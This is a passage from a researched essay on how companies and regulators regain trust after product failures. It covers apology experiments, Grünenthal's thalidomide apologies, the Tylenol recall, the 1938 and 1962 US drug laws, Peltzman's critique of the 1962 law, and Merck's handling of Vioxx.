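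The studies on both sides of the argument have other weaknesses. The experiments by Kim et al. and Fuoli et al. used students who had nothing at stake, had never dealt with the applicant or company, and answered soon after reading or watching, without waiting to see whether the promised improvement happened. An admission of guilt takes effect at once, but people can only learn over time whether a promise is kept. A short experiment will therefore undervalue an apology from a company that means to keep its promise, and overvalue one from a company that doesn't.

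Even so, more time may not always make apologies more effective. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which admissions worked better than denials when people had dealt with each other only briefly, but worse when they had done so for longer. In the money game described earlier, several rounds of fair returns did more to restore trust than an apology.

Gillespie and Daly conclude from their review that apologies tend to work best when they come soon after the failure, seem sincere, and follow an isolated lapse in an otherwise good relationship. Companies also benefit from disclosing the failure themselves, especially if nobody else was likely to discover it, although Ohlrogge and colleagues found no such benefit among investors. Apologies are often more effective when the company also offers something costly, such as compensation. After integrity failures, dismissing the people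 responsible also seems to help, particularly if they are leaders. Staying silent works poorly. But Gillespie and Daly warn that most of this research concerns trust between two individuals, and that trust in a group is harder to win back.

Public apologies may also have lost value because they are so common. Szanton (2025) describes research in which people reminded of the many recent high-profile apologies were more likely to expect an apology and less likely to find it satisfying.

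### Why denial is bad advice for a guilty company

Fuoli and colleagues explicitly warn against treating their results as advice for companies that know they are guilty to deny everything. Denial works in these experiments because people give the accused the benefit of the doubt, which they stop doing once guilt is clear.

In the hiring study by Kim and colleagues, an applicant who denied dishonesty scored 0.88 points higher than one who apologized, as long as the truth was unknown. Once the ruling showed that the applicant was guilty, denial scored 1.25 points lower than an apology. On those figures, a guilty applicant who cares only about being hired would do better to lie if the chance of exposure is below about 41%. The two numbers come from different groups of students, so the exact threshold means little, but the figures show that lying can help when exposure is unlikely.

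A large company's false denial is usually more likely to be exposed, because many employees may know what happened and lawyers and regulators can often demand its documents. Exposure probably also does more harm. Gillespie and Daly draw on case studies in which people treated a false denial as a second betrayal, which made trust harder to repair than if the company had admitted the original failure.

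In the earlier example, an AI developer's executive cut a tester's warning from the safety report before the hospital agent cancelled thousands of bookings. If the developer denied knowing about the fault, it would probably keep more customers than if it confessed, at least until the memo leaked. Until then, hospitals would go on relying on a company that had hidden a danger from them. If the memo never leaked, the developer would have regained trust it did not deserve.

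None of this applies to a company that has been falsely accused. It should deny the accusation, and the innocent applicant's scores suggest that apologising just to seem gracious would be a mistake.

### Grünenthal's apology for thalidomide

On 31 August 2012, Harald Stock, chief executive of the German drug maker Grünenthal, apologised to the survivors of thalidomide. About 10,000 children had been born with severe defects after their mothers took the drug, which the company withdrew in 1961. According to DW's *Thalidomide survivors still struggle 60 years on* (2021), Grünenthal had already paid 100 million German marks into a compensation fund, under a settlement that took away victims' right to sue it, and a further 50 million euros in 2009.

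Stock spoke at the unveiling of a memorial that the company had paid for. He expressed "sincere regrets about the consequences of thalidomide", as Chemistry World reported, and asked survivors to see the company's long silence as a sign of shock at what had happened to them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Apology from German thalidomide company after decades of silence* (2012), he said women had taken the drug unaware of the danger because the company's tests had failed to detect it.

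Many survivors were unimpressed by the thalidomide maker's apology. Ilonka Stebritz, spokesperson for a German survivors' association, told Kämper (2012), in *Thalidomide scandal*, that it covered only the company's decades of silence. A British campaigner quoted by Channel 4 News (2012) objected that a sincere apology is "one which actually admits wrongdoing". Freddie Astbury of the charity Thalidomide Agency UK said that if the company was serious it should start helping those affected financially, and lawyers for an Australian survivor called the apology "pathetic", according to The Local's *Thalidomide maker says sorry 50 years later* (2012). DW's *Thalidomide apology rejected* reported that many German survivors stayed away from the ceremony, which they considered a publicity stunt.

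Some of the reaction was favorable. Stebritz also called the apology a positive gesture, and Germany's ombudsman for disabled people welcomed it as an admission of wrongdoing. Stock seems to have disagreed that it was one. When a business magazine later asked whether he wanted to make amends, he replied that "we can only apologize for something if we believe we are also guilty."

This was hardly an apology by the standard of the experiments. The company expressed regret without accepting blame, perhaps because an admission could have been used against it in court. It also described a failure of competence, which people forgive more easily, but its audience had spent half a century forming their own view of the company. And it could offer little reform, since the drug had left the German market in 1961. The delay probably made things worse, but we can't separate its effect from that of the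 wording.

A second apology came closer to what survivors had asked for. In November 2021 the German survivors' association showed a filmed conversation in which Michael Wirtz, whose family owns Grünenthal, apologised to survivors and their families for "everything in these past 60 years". Wirtz said survivors expected the owners to speak for themselves and not hide behind the company or its lawyers.

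Grünenthal's *Our Responsibility Today* calls this apology a milestone in building trust. That is the company's own assessment, but the behaviour of the survivors' association gives it some support. In 2023 the association and the company's foundation set up a regular forum to plan projects, which suggests that the association's leaders did not wholly distrust the foundation. By then the foundation had been paying for adapted kitchens, cars and personal assistants for years, and it has now helped more than 1,000 people. This practical help may have mattered more than either apology. One survivor, Gunhild Krämer-Kornja, told DW that the company had "messed up" and that money rules the world, but also that she can turn to the company for help with adapting her home.

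### The Tylenol recall of 1982

Business schools usually teach a case that ended better for the company, the Tylenol poisonings of 1982. That autumn, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of the painkiller that someone had laced with cyanide. Tylenol's maker, Johnson & Johnson, stopped producing Extra-Strength Tylenol and eventually recalled about 31 million bottles, with a retail value of over $100 million according to Fortune's *The day poisoned Tylenol killed three people* (2024).

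Before the deaths, Tylenol had 35% of the American painkiller market, according to Fortune's *The fight to save Tylenol* (1982). The Christian Science Monitor's *New Tylenol fatality case finds Johnson & Johnson better able to regain stride* reports that this share fell by 75%, which would leave roughly 9%. The advertising executive Jerry Della Femina predicted that the Tylenol name would disappear within a year, according to Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022). Johnson & Johnson relaunched the product in tamper-resistant packaging. In October 1983, TIME's *Tylenol's Miracle Comeback* reported that public confidence had returned, and Tylenol regained its lead among painkillers other than aspirin.

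This recovery is better evidence of trust than the return to the polio vaccine after 1955, because anyone with a headache could have bought a rival painkiller, while frightened parents had no other vaccine to choose. Habit still explains some of the recovery. Mark Moriarty, a marketing professor, told The Christian Science Monitor that there is "a lot of inertia" in what people buy, and that customers weigh a setback against a long history of good experience. According to Fortune, Americans also had more faith in drug companies in 1982 than they do now.

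The recovery was also expensive. *Brand Names* (Klein, 2021) estimates that Johnson & Johnson's stock-market value fell by $2 billion, which was more than 20% and almost ten times the direct cost of the recall and lawsuits. *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital* (Mitchell, 1989) also found that the losses far exceeded both the direct costs and the losses of other painkiller makers. Investors evidently expected lasting damage to the brand even though the company had not poisoned anyone.

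Tylenol is a weak model for a company at fault because a poisoner caused the deaths. Johnson & Johnson could take responsibility for customers' safety without admitting that it had caused the deaths, so it gained credit for acting well and suffered little of the harm that comes from confessing. It was in the position of the innocent applicant in the job-interview experiments. New packaging also dealt directly with the underlying problem, which was that a stranger could open a bottle without leaving a trace. If the cyanide had come from the company's own factory and a manager had known about it, people would have asked why the same recall had not come sooner.

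## What did the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 repair?

Johnson & Johnson could recall Tylenol without admitting fault, but in 1937 a smaller American drug maker, the S.E. Massengill Company, had itself sold a poison, and its owner refused to accept responsibility. Congress responded in 1938 by changing the rules for every drug company, and did so again in 1962 after the thalidomide disaster. These laws probably did little for trust in any particular company, but they gave people a reason to take a new drug without trusting its maker, because someone else had checked the evidence.

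### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was an effective treatment for streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely for some time as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a Massengill salesman reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company's chief chemist found the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody tested its toxicity. A few animal experiments would have revealed the danger, as would a search of the medical journals, several of which had already reported that the solvent was toxic.

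The American Institute of the History of Pharmacy puts the toll at 105 deaths and more than 300 people hospitalized. Many of the dead were children with sore throats. When Massengill learned of the poisonings, it sent telegrams asking for the product back but did not say that it could kill. It sent a stronger warning only after the FDA insisted. Almost all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists then searched for the bottles, and they recovered all of the 240 gallons except the roughly six that had caused all the deaths.

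The owner, Samuel Massengill, expressed regret but argued that the company had made the product correctly and could not have foreseen the result. "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part," he said. The law partly supported him because it did not require safety tests. According to Ballentine, the FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied alcohol, and the product contained none. If the label had said "solution", the company would have broken no law. The company paid a $26,100 fine and stayed in business until a larger firm bought it in 1971. Evidently, a company could survive a catastrophic competence failure without a real apology.

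### What the 1938 Act required

The FDA had wanted more power for years, but the bill stalled in Congress until the elixir deaths. Under the Act (text posted by the Farm-to-Consumer Legal Defense Fund, 2018), a company had to apply before selling a new drug. It had to submit full reports of its safety tests, along with the drug's ingredients, manufacturing methods and proposed label. Officials could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or did not show that the drug was safe.

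But if officials did nothing, the application took effect on the sixtieth day. They could postpone that date to no later than 180 days after the company applied. The company had to produce the evidence, but a busy official could let a drug through by not reviewing it in time.

The Act also exempted drugs that experts were using for research. Seidman, in *Protection or Overprotection in Drug Regulation?*, writes that nobody effectively supervised these tests, even those on humans. Companies also didn't have to show that their drugs worked, although the FDA did consider whether lifesaving drugs worked, reasoning that a risky drug is only worth taking if it does some good.

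### Thalidomide

Thalidomide, for which Grünenthal apologised half a century later, was a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. Clarke's *50 Years Ago* notes that Canada and 20 European and African countries approved it. The American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer who had helped to study the elixir's toxicity as a student. She considered the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the sixty-day review period. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia connected the drug with birth defects. Richardson-Merrell then withdrew its application, so the FDA never formally rejected it.

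Thalidomide harmed some Americans, though for most it was a near miss. Under the research exemption, the company had given more than 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 doctors. Seidman reports that about 20,000 patients received the drug, including 624 who were reportedly pregnant, and that doctors had no legal duty to tell them it was experimental. Ten children were born with defects after their mothers took tablets supplied within the country. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) counts 17 American cases, which probably includes women who got the drug abroad.

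Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill was already before Congress, but it was in trouble. According to a former FDA official's essay in Asterisk, Kefauver's staff leaked the story of Kelsey's stand to *The Washington Post*, which published it in July 1962. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and Congress passed the bill in October. The essay draws on Daniel Carpenter's history of the agency, which treats the publicity as a deliberate and well-timed campaign.

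Critics argue that the 1962 law did not fit the thalidomide disaster well. A Cato Institute article (2024) quotes two drug researchers who believe thalidomide would have passed the tests the law required. They have a point about its best-known requirement, proof that a drug works, because thalidomide was an effective sedative. The law's rules for human trials were much more relevant, since American women had been exposed to the drug through supposed trials.

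### What the 1962 amendments changed

The U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) amended the 1938 Act, and together the two laws moved the burden of proof a long way:

| | Before 1938 | 1938 Act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company had to show before sale | Nothing | Safety | Safety and effectiveness |
| What happened if the regulator did nothing | The company needed no permission | The drug could go on sale after 60 days | The drug stayed off the market |
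| Trials on people | No federal control | Exempt, with almost no supervision | The FDA could demand animal tests first; researchers had to seek consent, with exceptions |
| Harms found after approval | No duty to report | No general duty to report | Companies had to keep records and report as the FDA required |

Companies had to prove effectiveness with "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. Doctors' testimonials, which had made up much of the evidence in earlier applications, were no longer enough. The FDA had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing. The agency could later withdraw a drug if new evidence showed that the drug was unsafe or failed to show that it worked. The government could suspend approval immediately if a drug posed an imminent danger.

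The 1962 law required researchers to tell people that a drug was experimental and get their consent, except where the researchers thought this was "not feasible" or against the person's interests. These exceptions weakened the rule by leaving the decision to the doctors who had been handing out thalidomide. The FDA narrowed the exceptions in 1966.

### The review of older drugs

The effectiveness rule also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared between 1938 and 1962 on safety alone. In 1966 the agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to organise panels of outside experts to judge these drugs. By 1984 the review had covered 3,443 products and classed 2,225 as effective and 1,051 as not effective. The other 167 were still undecided.

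Some companies fought the review in court. In 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a company that sold products containing citrus bioflavonoid, a plant compound. The company had submitted no well-controlled studies and argued that its products were exempt because they were on sale before the law passed.

The review is good evidence that the 1962 law made drugs more trustworthy, though the law's effect on trust is a separate question. Nearly a third of the products lacked adequate proof that they worked, yet doctors had been prescribing them for years. But the review was very slow, and many patients kept paying for useless drugs while the panels and courts deliberated.

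### Britain's response

Britain had no system for approving new drugs when thalidomide went on sale there. In 1963 the government set up the Committee on Safety of Drugs, chaired by the physician Derrick Dunlop, to examine drugs before trials and sale. The committee had no legal powers. It relied on a promise from the industry's trade associations that their members would not sell a drug without its agreement. This arrangement lasted until 1971, when a 1968 licensing law took effect.

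The committee also started the Yellow Card scheme in 1964. It sent doctors and dentists prepaid yellow cards on which they could report any suspected drug reaction without having to prove the cause. The cards went straight to the committee, so companies could not filter the reports. The American law, by contrast, made the manufacturer responsible for reporting. The weakness of the British scheme was that it depended on busy doctors to suspect the drug.

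### Did the laws restore confidence?

Polls from the time are scarce, so most of the evidence is indirect. Americans certainly kept taking medicines. Figures in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas) imply that prescription drug sales grew from about $2.0 billion in 1961 to about $4.4 billion in 1971, a large increase even after inflation. But sales might have grown just as fast without the law, especially once the government began paying for more people's health care in 1965. It isn't even clear that confidence had fallen before the law passed.

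New drugs should be a better test, because those are what the FDA approves. The average new drug earned $1.7 million a year in its first three years if it came out in 1957–61, and $3.2 million if it came out in 1967–71. This increase is not good evidence of growing confidence, because the whole market grew faster, and the average new drug's share of all prescription sales fell from about 0.09% to 0.07%. Doctors also made most of these choices, so the figures are weak evidence of what patients thought.

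There are no good surveys of whether the laws created confidence. The most developed argument that they did is Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010). He argues that the FDA's power came mainly from its reputation among groups including Congress, scientists, drug companies and the public. The agency had organised the search for the elixir and held back thalidomide, and by the 1960s and 1970s it was among the most admired public bodies in the world. People therefore came to trust a product because the FDA had approved it. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (*Peering into gearworks of FDA*, 2010) that the agency's reputation is compelling to the public because "people believe that the agency has kept them safe".

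*Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) uses a mathematical model to show how this could work even if approval made drugs no safer. In the model, a company knows more than the regulator about its product, but neither knows exactly how good it is. Before applying for approval, the company can pay for experiments whose results everyone can see. The regulator can veto the product and has a higher standard than the company.

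Suppose a drug has worked in 3 of 10 tests, an estimated success rate of 30%, and the regulator requires 32%. Without the regulator, the company would sell the drug immediately, because further tests cost money. Because the regulator can veto the drug, the company has to test again. If the next test succeeds, the estimate rises to 4 in 11, or about 36%, and the drug can pass, but if it fails, the estimate falls to 3 in 11, or about 27%, and the drug cannot. Either way, the regulator's requirement produces more evidence. Consumers in the model are therefore less uncertain about the products that get through, which makes them more willing to try one and to switch to a better one.

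This mechanism is plausible, but it comes from theory, not from measurements of what happened after 1938 or 1962. The theory includes only one company and omits many of the costs of regulation. It also assumes that the experiments are unbiased and that users benefit from the results, so it does not apply where a company can hide bad results. The local board's power to close the plant in Slovic's nuclear survey offers some indirect support, because it suggests that an outside veto reassures people more than a company's good behaviour does.

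If Carpenter is right, the laws mostly moved trust from the drug maker to the regulator. That works well as long as the regulator deserves the trust, and the Kelsey story is a reason for some caution. The public learned that the FDA had kept a terrible drug off the US market, but the agency had also let 20,000 people take it in trials that hardly anyone supervised, so its reputation was somewhat better than its record. Not everyone accepts Carpenter's emphasis on reputation. *Drug Kingpin*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, praised his history but found it less useful for explaining what motivates regulators.

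### Did the 1962 law keep out useful drugs?

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known criticism of the 1962 law. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on measures of demand, such as the number of prescriptions. He then predicted how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the law, and attributed the whole shortfall to the law. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, summarises the result as a fall from 41 new drugs a year to 16.

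This would have helped patients if the missing drugs had been useless, so Peltzman also looked for signs that doctors had been wasting money on ineffective ones. If they had, he reasoned, sales of new drugs before 1962 should have dropped as doctors learned from experience. He found little sign of such a drop. He estimated that patients saved about $100 million a year by buying fewer ineffective drugs but lost $350–450 million from having fewer new drugs, less information and higher prices. He compared the law's overall effect on patients to a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

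At Senate hearings in 1973, which Seidman describes, the FDA replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had held steady. It also objected to putting a price on a child born without arms or legs. Peltzman answered that the FDA's list of important drugs was subjective, and that an unpublished version of it did show a fall. His model had also allowed for the earlier decline. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, repeatedly demanded the name of one valuable drug that Americans could not get. His demand overlooked drugs that nobody had developed, which could not be named.

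Nelson had a better argument about doctors. Peltzman's method assumes that doctors eventually notice when a drug doesn't work, but Nelson cited a drug that they often prescribed even though most experts thought they should almost never use it. The review of older drugs supports him. If hundreds of ineffective products could stay on sale for years, steady sales are weak evidence that a drug works. But the review covered many products besides the new chemical compounds Peltzman studied, so it does not show that his estimate for those compounds was wrong.

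The scandal and the law also arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. Grabowski and colleagues quote the economist Stanley Lebergott, who argued that thalidomide itself had made doctors, patients and companies warier of new drugs, and would have done so even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Peltzman found that demand for new drugs was lower after 1962 and blamed the law's limits on advertising. If Lebergott was right, the lower demand may reflect a loss of trust that the law repaired only partly or not at all.

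Thalidomide frightened British doctors too, but Britain regulated drugs less strictly, so comparing the two countries helps separate the effect of the law from the effect of the scare. Grabowski and colleagues found that companies got fewer new drugs for their research money in both countries, but that the fall was steeper in the United States. So the 1962 law probably reduced innovation, but by less than Peltzman thought.

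The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs on sale in the two countries between 1962 and 1971 and concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained by its caution. The FDA took him more seriously than it had taken Peltzman. It had approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, partly because one sceptical official could block them. The agency changed its procedures, and in 1974 Wardell told the Senate that it had improved markedly.

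But both men mentioned practolol, a heart drug, as one of those missing from the American market. In the mid-1970s British doctors discovered that it could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use. The Yellow Card scheme had largely missed the problem, because few doctors thought to blame a heart drug for sore eyes. Wardell expected some harm and thought the benefits outweighed it. He may still have been right, but the case is a reason to doubt that anyone in 1973 could weigh the benefits and harms accurately.

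### Thalidomide's return

Wardell wanted to keep drug regulation but have the FDA rely less on a single yes-or-no decision before sale, and more on surveillance afterwards and controls over how doctors used a drug. Thalidomide itself became a test of that idea. An FDA lawyer told Seidman in the 1970s that if thalidomide cured leukaemia, "it would be on the market today". In July 1998 the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy. In 2006 the agency also approved it for multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer that many doctors were already treating with it.

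The new maker was Celgene, an American company with no part in the original disaster. Doctors, pharmacies and patients all had to register with its safety programme, and patients could get no more than 28 days' supply of the drug at a time. Women who could become pregnant had to use two forms of contraception and take regular pregnancy tests, and men had to use condoms. Celgene consulted Canadian survivors of thalidomide when it designed the programme. The survivors hated the idea of the drug's return but preferred strict controls to the illegal imports that some AIDS patients were already using.

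More than 100,000 patients had registered by the mid-2000s, and there were very few confirmed pregnancies. That is a strong result, although only about one patient in twenty was a woman who could become pregnant. In Brazil, where doctors had continued to use thalidomide for leprosy, children were still being born with the same defects in the 2000s.

The American experience shows that controls can make a notorious product acceptable to people who badly need it. It is weaker evidence that they restore trust, since a patient with incurable cancer may take a drug without trusting anyone involved. The controls required tests and registers so that safety would not depend on the company's word or the patient's memory. They also gave Celgene an advantage over its competitors. In 2014 the generic drug maker Mylan sued Celgene, accusing it of using the safety rules as an excuse to withhold the samples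 Mylan needed to develop a cheaper version.

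## Did trust return after the painkiller Vioxx was withdrawn?

The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 gave the FDA strong powers over drugs before they went on sale but much weaker ones afterwards. The weaker powers mattered for Vioxx, a painkiller that about 20 million Americans took before its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Congress strengthened the FDA's powers in 2007. It is harder to say whether the public's trust returned, because the steep fall often blamed on Vioxx happened before Merck withdrew it.

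### Why Vioxx looked safer

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and swelling, but the stomach needs COX-1, so these drugs can cause ulcers and bleeding. Vioxx blocked only COX-2. It relieved pain no better than the older drugs, so its main attraction was safety.

Blocking COX-1 also makes blood clots less likely, which is how aspirin prevents heart attacks. Vioxx lacked this effect. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, told the Senate Finance Committee that Vioxx also suppressed one of the blood vessels' own defences against clotting (*FDA, Merck and Vioxx*, 2004). Merck's scientists had been discussing the heart risk since 1996.

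In the short trials before approval, 12 of 1,631 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event (0.74%), compared with 1 of 412 on a placebo (0.24%). Those numbers are too small to compare reliably, and the FDA's reviewer wrote that settling the question would take a larger database. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999 after a six-month priority review, and the label did not mention heart attacks.

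### The VIGOR trial

Merck had already started a much larger trial, VIGOR, which compared a high dose of Vioxx with naproxen in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. *Comparison of upper gastrointestinal toxicity of rofecoxib and naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported that ulcers, bleeding and similar problems were less than half as common with Vioxx, at 2.1 per 100 patients a year against 4.5 with naproxen. But 0.4% of the Vioxx group had heart attacks, against 0.1% of the naproxen group. The full count, released later, was 20 heart attacks against 4. Psaty estimated that giving 1,000 patients Vioxx instead of naproxen for a year would mean 24 fewer stomach problems, about eight of them severe, and six more heart attacks.

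The VIGOR trial compared Vioxx with naproxen but had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. But naproxen would have had to prevent four in every five heart attacks to account for the whole difference between the two groups, and Merck's own scientists had earlier estimated aspirin's protective effect at only 25 to 30%.

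### Twenty-two months without a label change

Merck gave the FDA the results in June 2000, but the label did not change until 11 April 2002. Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the hearing, said Merck marketed Vioxx aggressively in the meantime, while most doctors and patients were unaware of the risk. Merck claimed a "favorable cardiovascular safety profile" in a press release, a claim the FDA called "simply incomprehensible" in September 2001.

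The FDA could not order a company to change a label, so it had to negotiate or threaten to take the drug off the market. In the Senate Finance Committee's hearing record, *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, said that such a change normally took several months at most. She also said that Merck had acted responsibly and was collecting more data during the delay. The new label put the heart risk under "Precautions" instead of "Warnings". According to David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug safety office, the change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

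Merck considered but did not run a trial designed to measure the heart risk. A slide prepared for senior executives included the words "no compelling marketing need for such a study". Gurkirpal Singh, a Stanford rheumatologist who had given lectures sponsored by Merck, testified that he had repeatedly asked the company for more of the VIGOR data and was warned that Merck could make his life "very difficult". The threats stopped after a colleague complained to Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, and Singh said the company had answered his questions promptly ever since.

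### The withdrawal

The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial that tested whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel by comparing an ordinary dose with a placebo in 2,586 patients. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, by Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, reports that 46 patients in the Vioxx group had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events, compared with 26 in the placebo group. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patients a year, or about seven extra events a year for every 1,000 patients. The difference became apparent only after 18 months of treatment.

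The trial's safety board recommended stopping it, and Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004, within about a week of receiving the data. Two million people were taking the drug, and its sales had reached $2.5 billion the year before. Merck gave up those sales without an order from the FDA, much as Johnson & Johnson had accepted the cost of recalling Tylenol. Unlike in the Tylenol case, however, the danger came from the company's own drug, and there had been signs of it in the VIGOR trial four years earlier.

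### How many people did Vioxx harm?

Graham had studied patient records at Kaiser Permanente, a large health insurer and hospital group in California. An FDA memo based on that study estimated that Vioxx might have contributed to 27,785 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States between 1999 and 2003, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Researcher Says Supervisors Delayed Vioxx Study That Found Cardiovascular Risks*. In his Senate testimony, Graham called this figure very conservative. Using the risks found in the VIGOR and APPROVe trials instead, he estimated 88,000 to 139,000 cases, and he thought 30 to 40% of those people had died. KFF Health News' *FDA Allows Research on Painkiller Vioxx by Graham To Be Published* puts his upper estimate at about 55,000 deaths.

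The Pink Sheet's *Merck, FDA Dispute Safety Reviewer's Estimate Of Vioxx-Related Events* reported Gilmartin's reply that nobody could estimate the number from the available data. Kweder said that "these are not real deaths" but the output of a mathematical model, and that death rates were equal in VIGOR's two groups. Her point about VIGOR is weak, because the trial was too small to detect a modest difference in deaths. But she was right that the estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. VIGOR tested a higher dose than most patients took, and many patients took Vioxx for less than the 18 months after which APPROVe found a difference.

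The next year, *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (Graham, Campen and colleagues, 2005) found that the odds of serious heart disease were 59% higher with Vioxx than with Celebrex, a competing COX-2 drug. The odds were about 3.6 times as high at high doses and 47% higher at ordinary doses, though the increase at ordinary doses fell just short of statistical significance. The study also found no sign that naproxen protected the heart. About 27% of the study's cases were fatal. If that rate applied to Graham's range of 88,000 to 139,000 cases, there would have been roughly 24,000 to 38,000 deaths, well below 55,000. Vioxx seems to have caused tens of thousands of heart attacks, but the number of deaths is very uncertain.

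Graham also attacked his own agency. He said his managers had pressed him to soften his conclusions about high doses, while Kweder wrote that Graham had revised them voluntarily. Graham told the senators that the FDA was "incapable of protecting America against another Vioxx", partly because the office that approved a drug also decided what to do if it later proved dangerous.

### What the lawsuits uncovered

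Thousands of patients sued Merck, and their lawyers obtained internal documents. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), written by the editors of the medical journal that had published VIGOR, reported that the VIGOR article omitted three heart attacks, all in the Vioxx group. A memo showed that at least two of the article's authors had known about them four and a half months before publication. The authors replied that the heart attacks happened after a cut-off date set in advance.

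Adding the three cases raised the relative risk only from 4.25 to 5. But none of the three patients had a medical reason to take aspirin, and the article had suggested that the extra risk was largely confined to patients who had one. The editors called that conclusion misleading.

Psaty and Kronmal (2008) used documents from the lawsuits to examine Merck's trials of Vioxx in people with Alzheimer's disease. In April 2001, Merck's own analysis found roughly twice the death rate on Vioxx as on placebo. The report it gave the FDA that July used a method that left out many deaths that occurred after patients stopped treatment, which made the difference look smaller. This is stronger evidence of an integrity failure than the VIGOR dispute, in which Merck's scientists may have sincerely believed a bad explanation.

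### The review that Merck's board ordered

In November 2004 Merck's board set up a special committee of outside directors to investigate how senior managers had handled Vioxx. The committee hired John Martin, a former federal judge at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. His team interviewed 115 people and spent more than 53,000 hours on the investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*. Merck paid about $21 million for it. The board published the result, known as the Martin report, on 6 September 2006.

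Martin's report in effect found a competence failure rather than an integrity failure. It concluded that "management acted with integrity", as Insurance Journal's *Merck Audit Claims Vioxx Execs Acted Responsibly* (2006) quoted it, and found no basis for the claim that executives had knowingly put patients at risk. But it criticised "poor judgment and errors", including public statements that played down the danger, according to FDAnews' *Vioxx Report Clears Merck of Ignoring Risks, but Slams "Poor Judgment"*. It also blamed the sales team for dubious marketing and found no evidence that senior managers had encouraged it, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *'Merck Did Nothing Wrong,' Martin Report says* (2006).

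The report did not persuade critics such as Mark Lanier, a lawyer for patients, who called it a whitewash. Berenson (2006), in *Merck Inquiry Backs Conduct Over Vioxx*, pointed out that its main text seemed to contain no company documents that were not already public, and that the investigators had not interviewed Merck's best-known scientific critics. A securities lawyer told the Los Angeles Times that lawyers are "not paid to be impartial". According to Claims Journal (2006), one of the investigators said nobody had directly asked the team about conflicts of interest, because professional ethics would require its members to disclose any. Martin's argument that the report's size was evidence of its independence is not convincing.

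William Bowen, who chaired the committee, had a better one. He said an earlier investigation of another company, which Martin had led with him, had produced unfavourable findings.

The patients' lawyers went to court to get Martin's interview notes and drafts, arguing that the report was really a publicity exercise. Martin's law firm had hired public relations companies, and the report had come out less than a week before a Vioxx trial. Merck replied that Martin had done the work to help the board deal with lawsuits and government investigations. In *In re* (2007), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana agreed that this was the main purpose, and the notes stayed private.

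Merck kept the notes confidential by arguing that the report was part of its legal preparations, and that argument made the report harder to accept as impartial. Outsiders could read the conclusions but could not check what witnesses had said. The judge observed, however, that the patients' lawyers had access to the same employees and documents as Martin, so the ruling probably did not keep any decisive evidence from them.

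No pollster seems to have asked whether the report changed anyone's opinion of Merck. The company's shares had largely recovered before the report appeared, so investors didn't need it to regain confidence.

### The settlements

By September 2006 Merck had won four jury trials and lost four. In November 2007 the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the patients' claims, without admitting fault. In 2011 it agreed to pay $950 million to settle with the US government, and pleaded guilty to promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. British regulators investigated whether the company had withheld data, but decided in 2006 that they lacked the evidence to prosecute. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Still feeling the Vioxx pain*, lawsuits had cost Merck nearly $6 billion by 2014, compared with about $11 billion in revenue from the drug.

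These payments are poor evidence of either guilt or reform. A company may settle because trials are expensive, and a settlement without an admission leaves the public unsure what happened. Harlan Krumholz, a Yale cardiologist who gave expert evidence for patients in two trials, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that Merck's internal emails did not show people trying to harm anyone. He thought they had believed in the drug and exaggerated its benefits.

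### The 2006 report and the 2007 Act

Soon after the withdrawal, the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, the health arm of the National Academies, to study the country's drug safety system. Graham told the Senate not to "expect anything meaningful or effective from this exercise."

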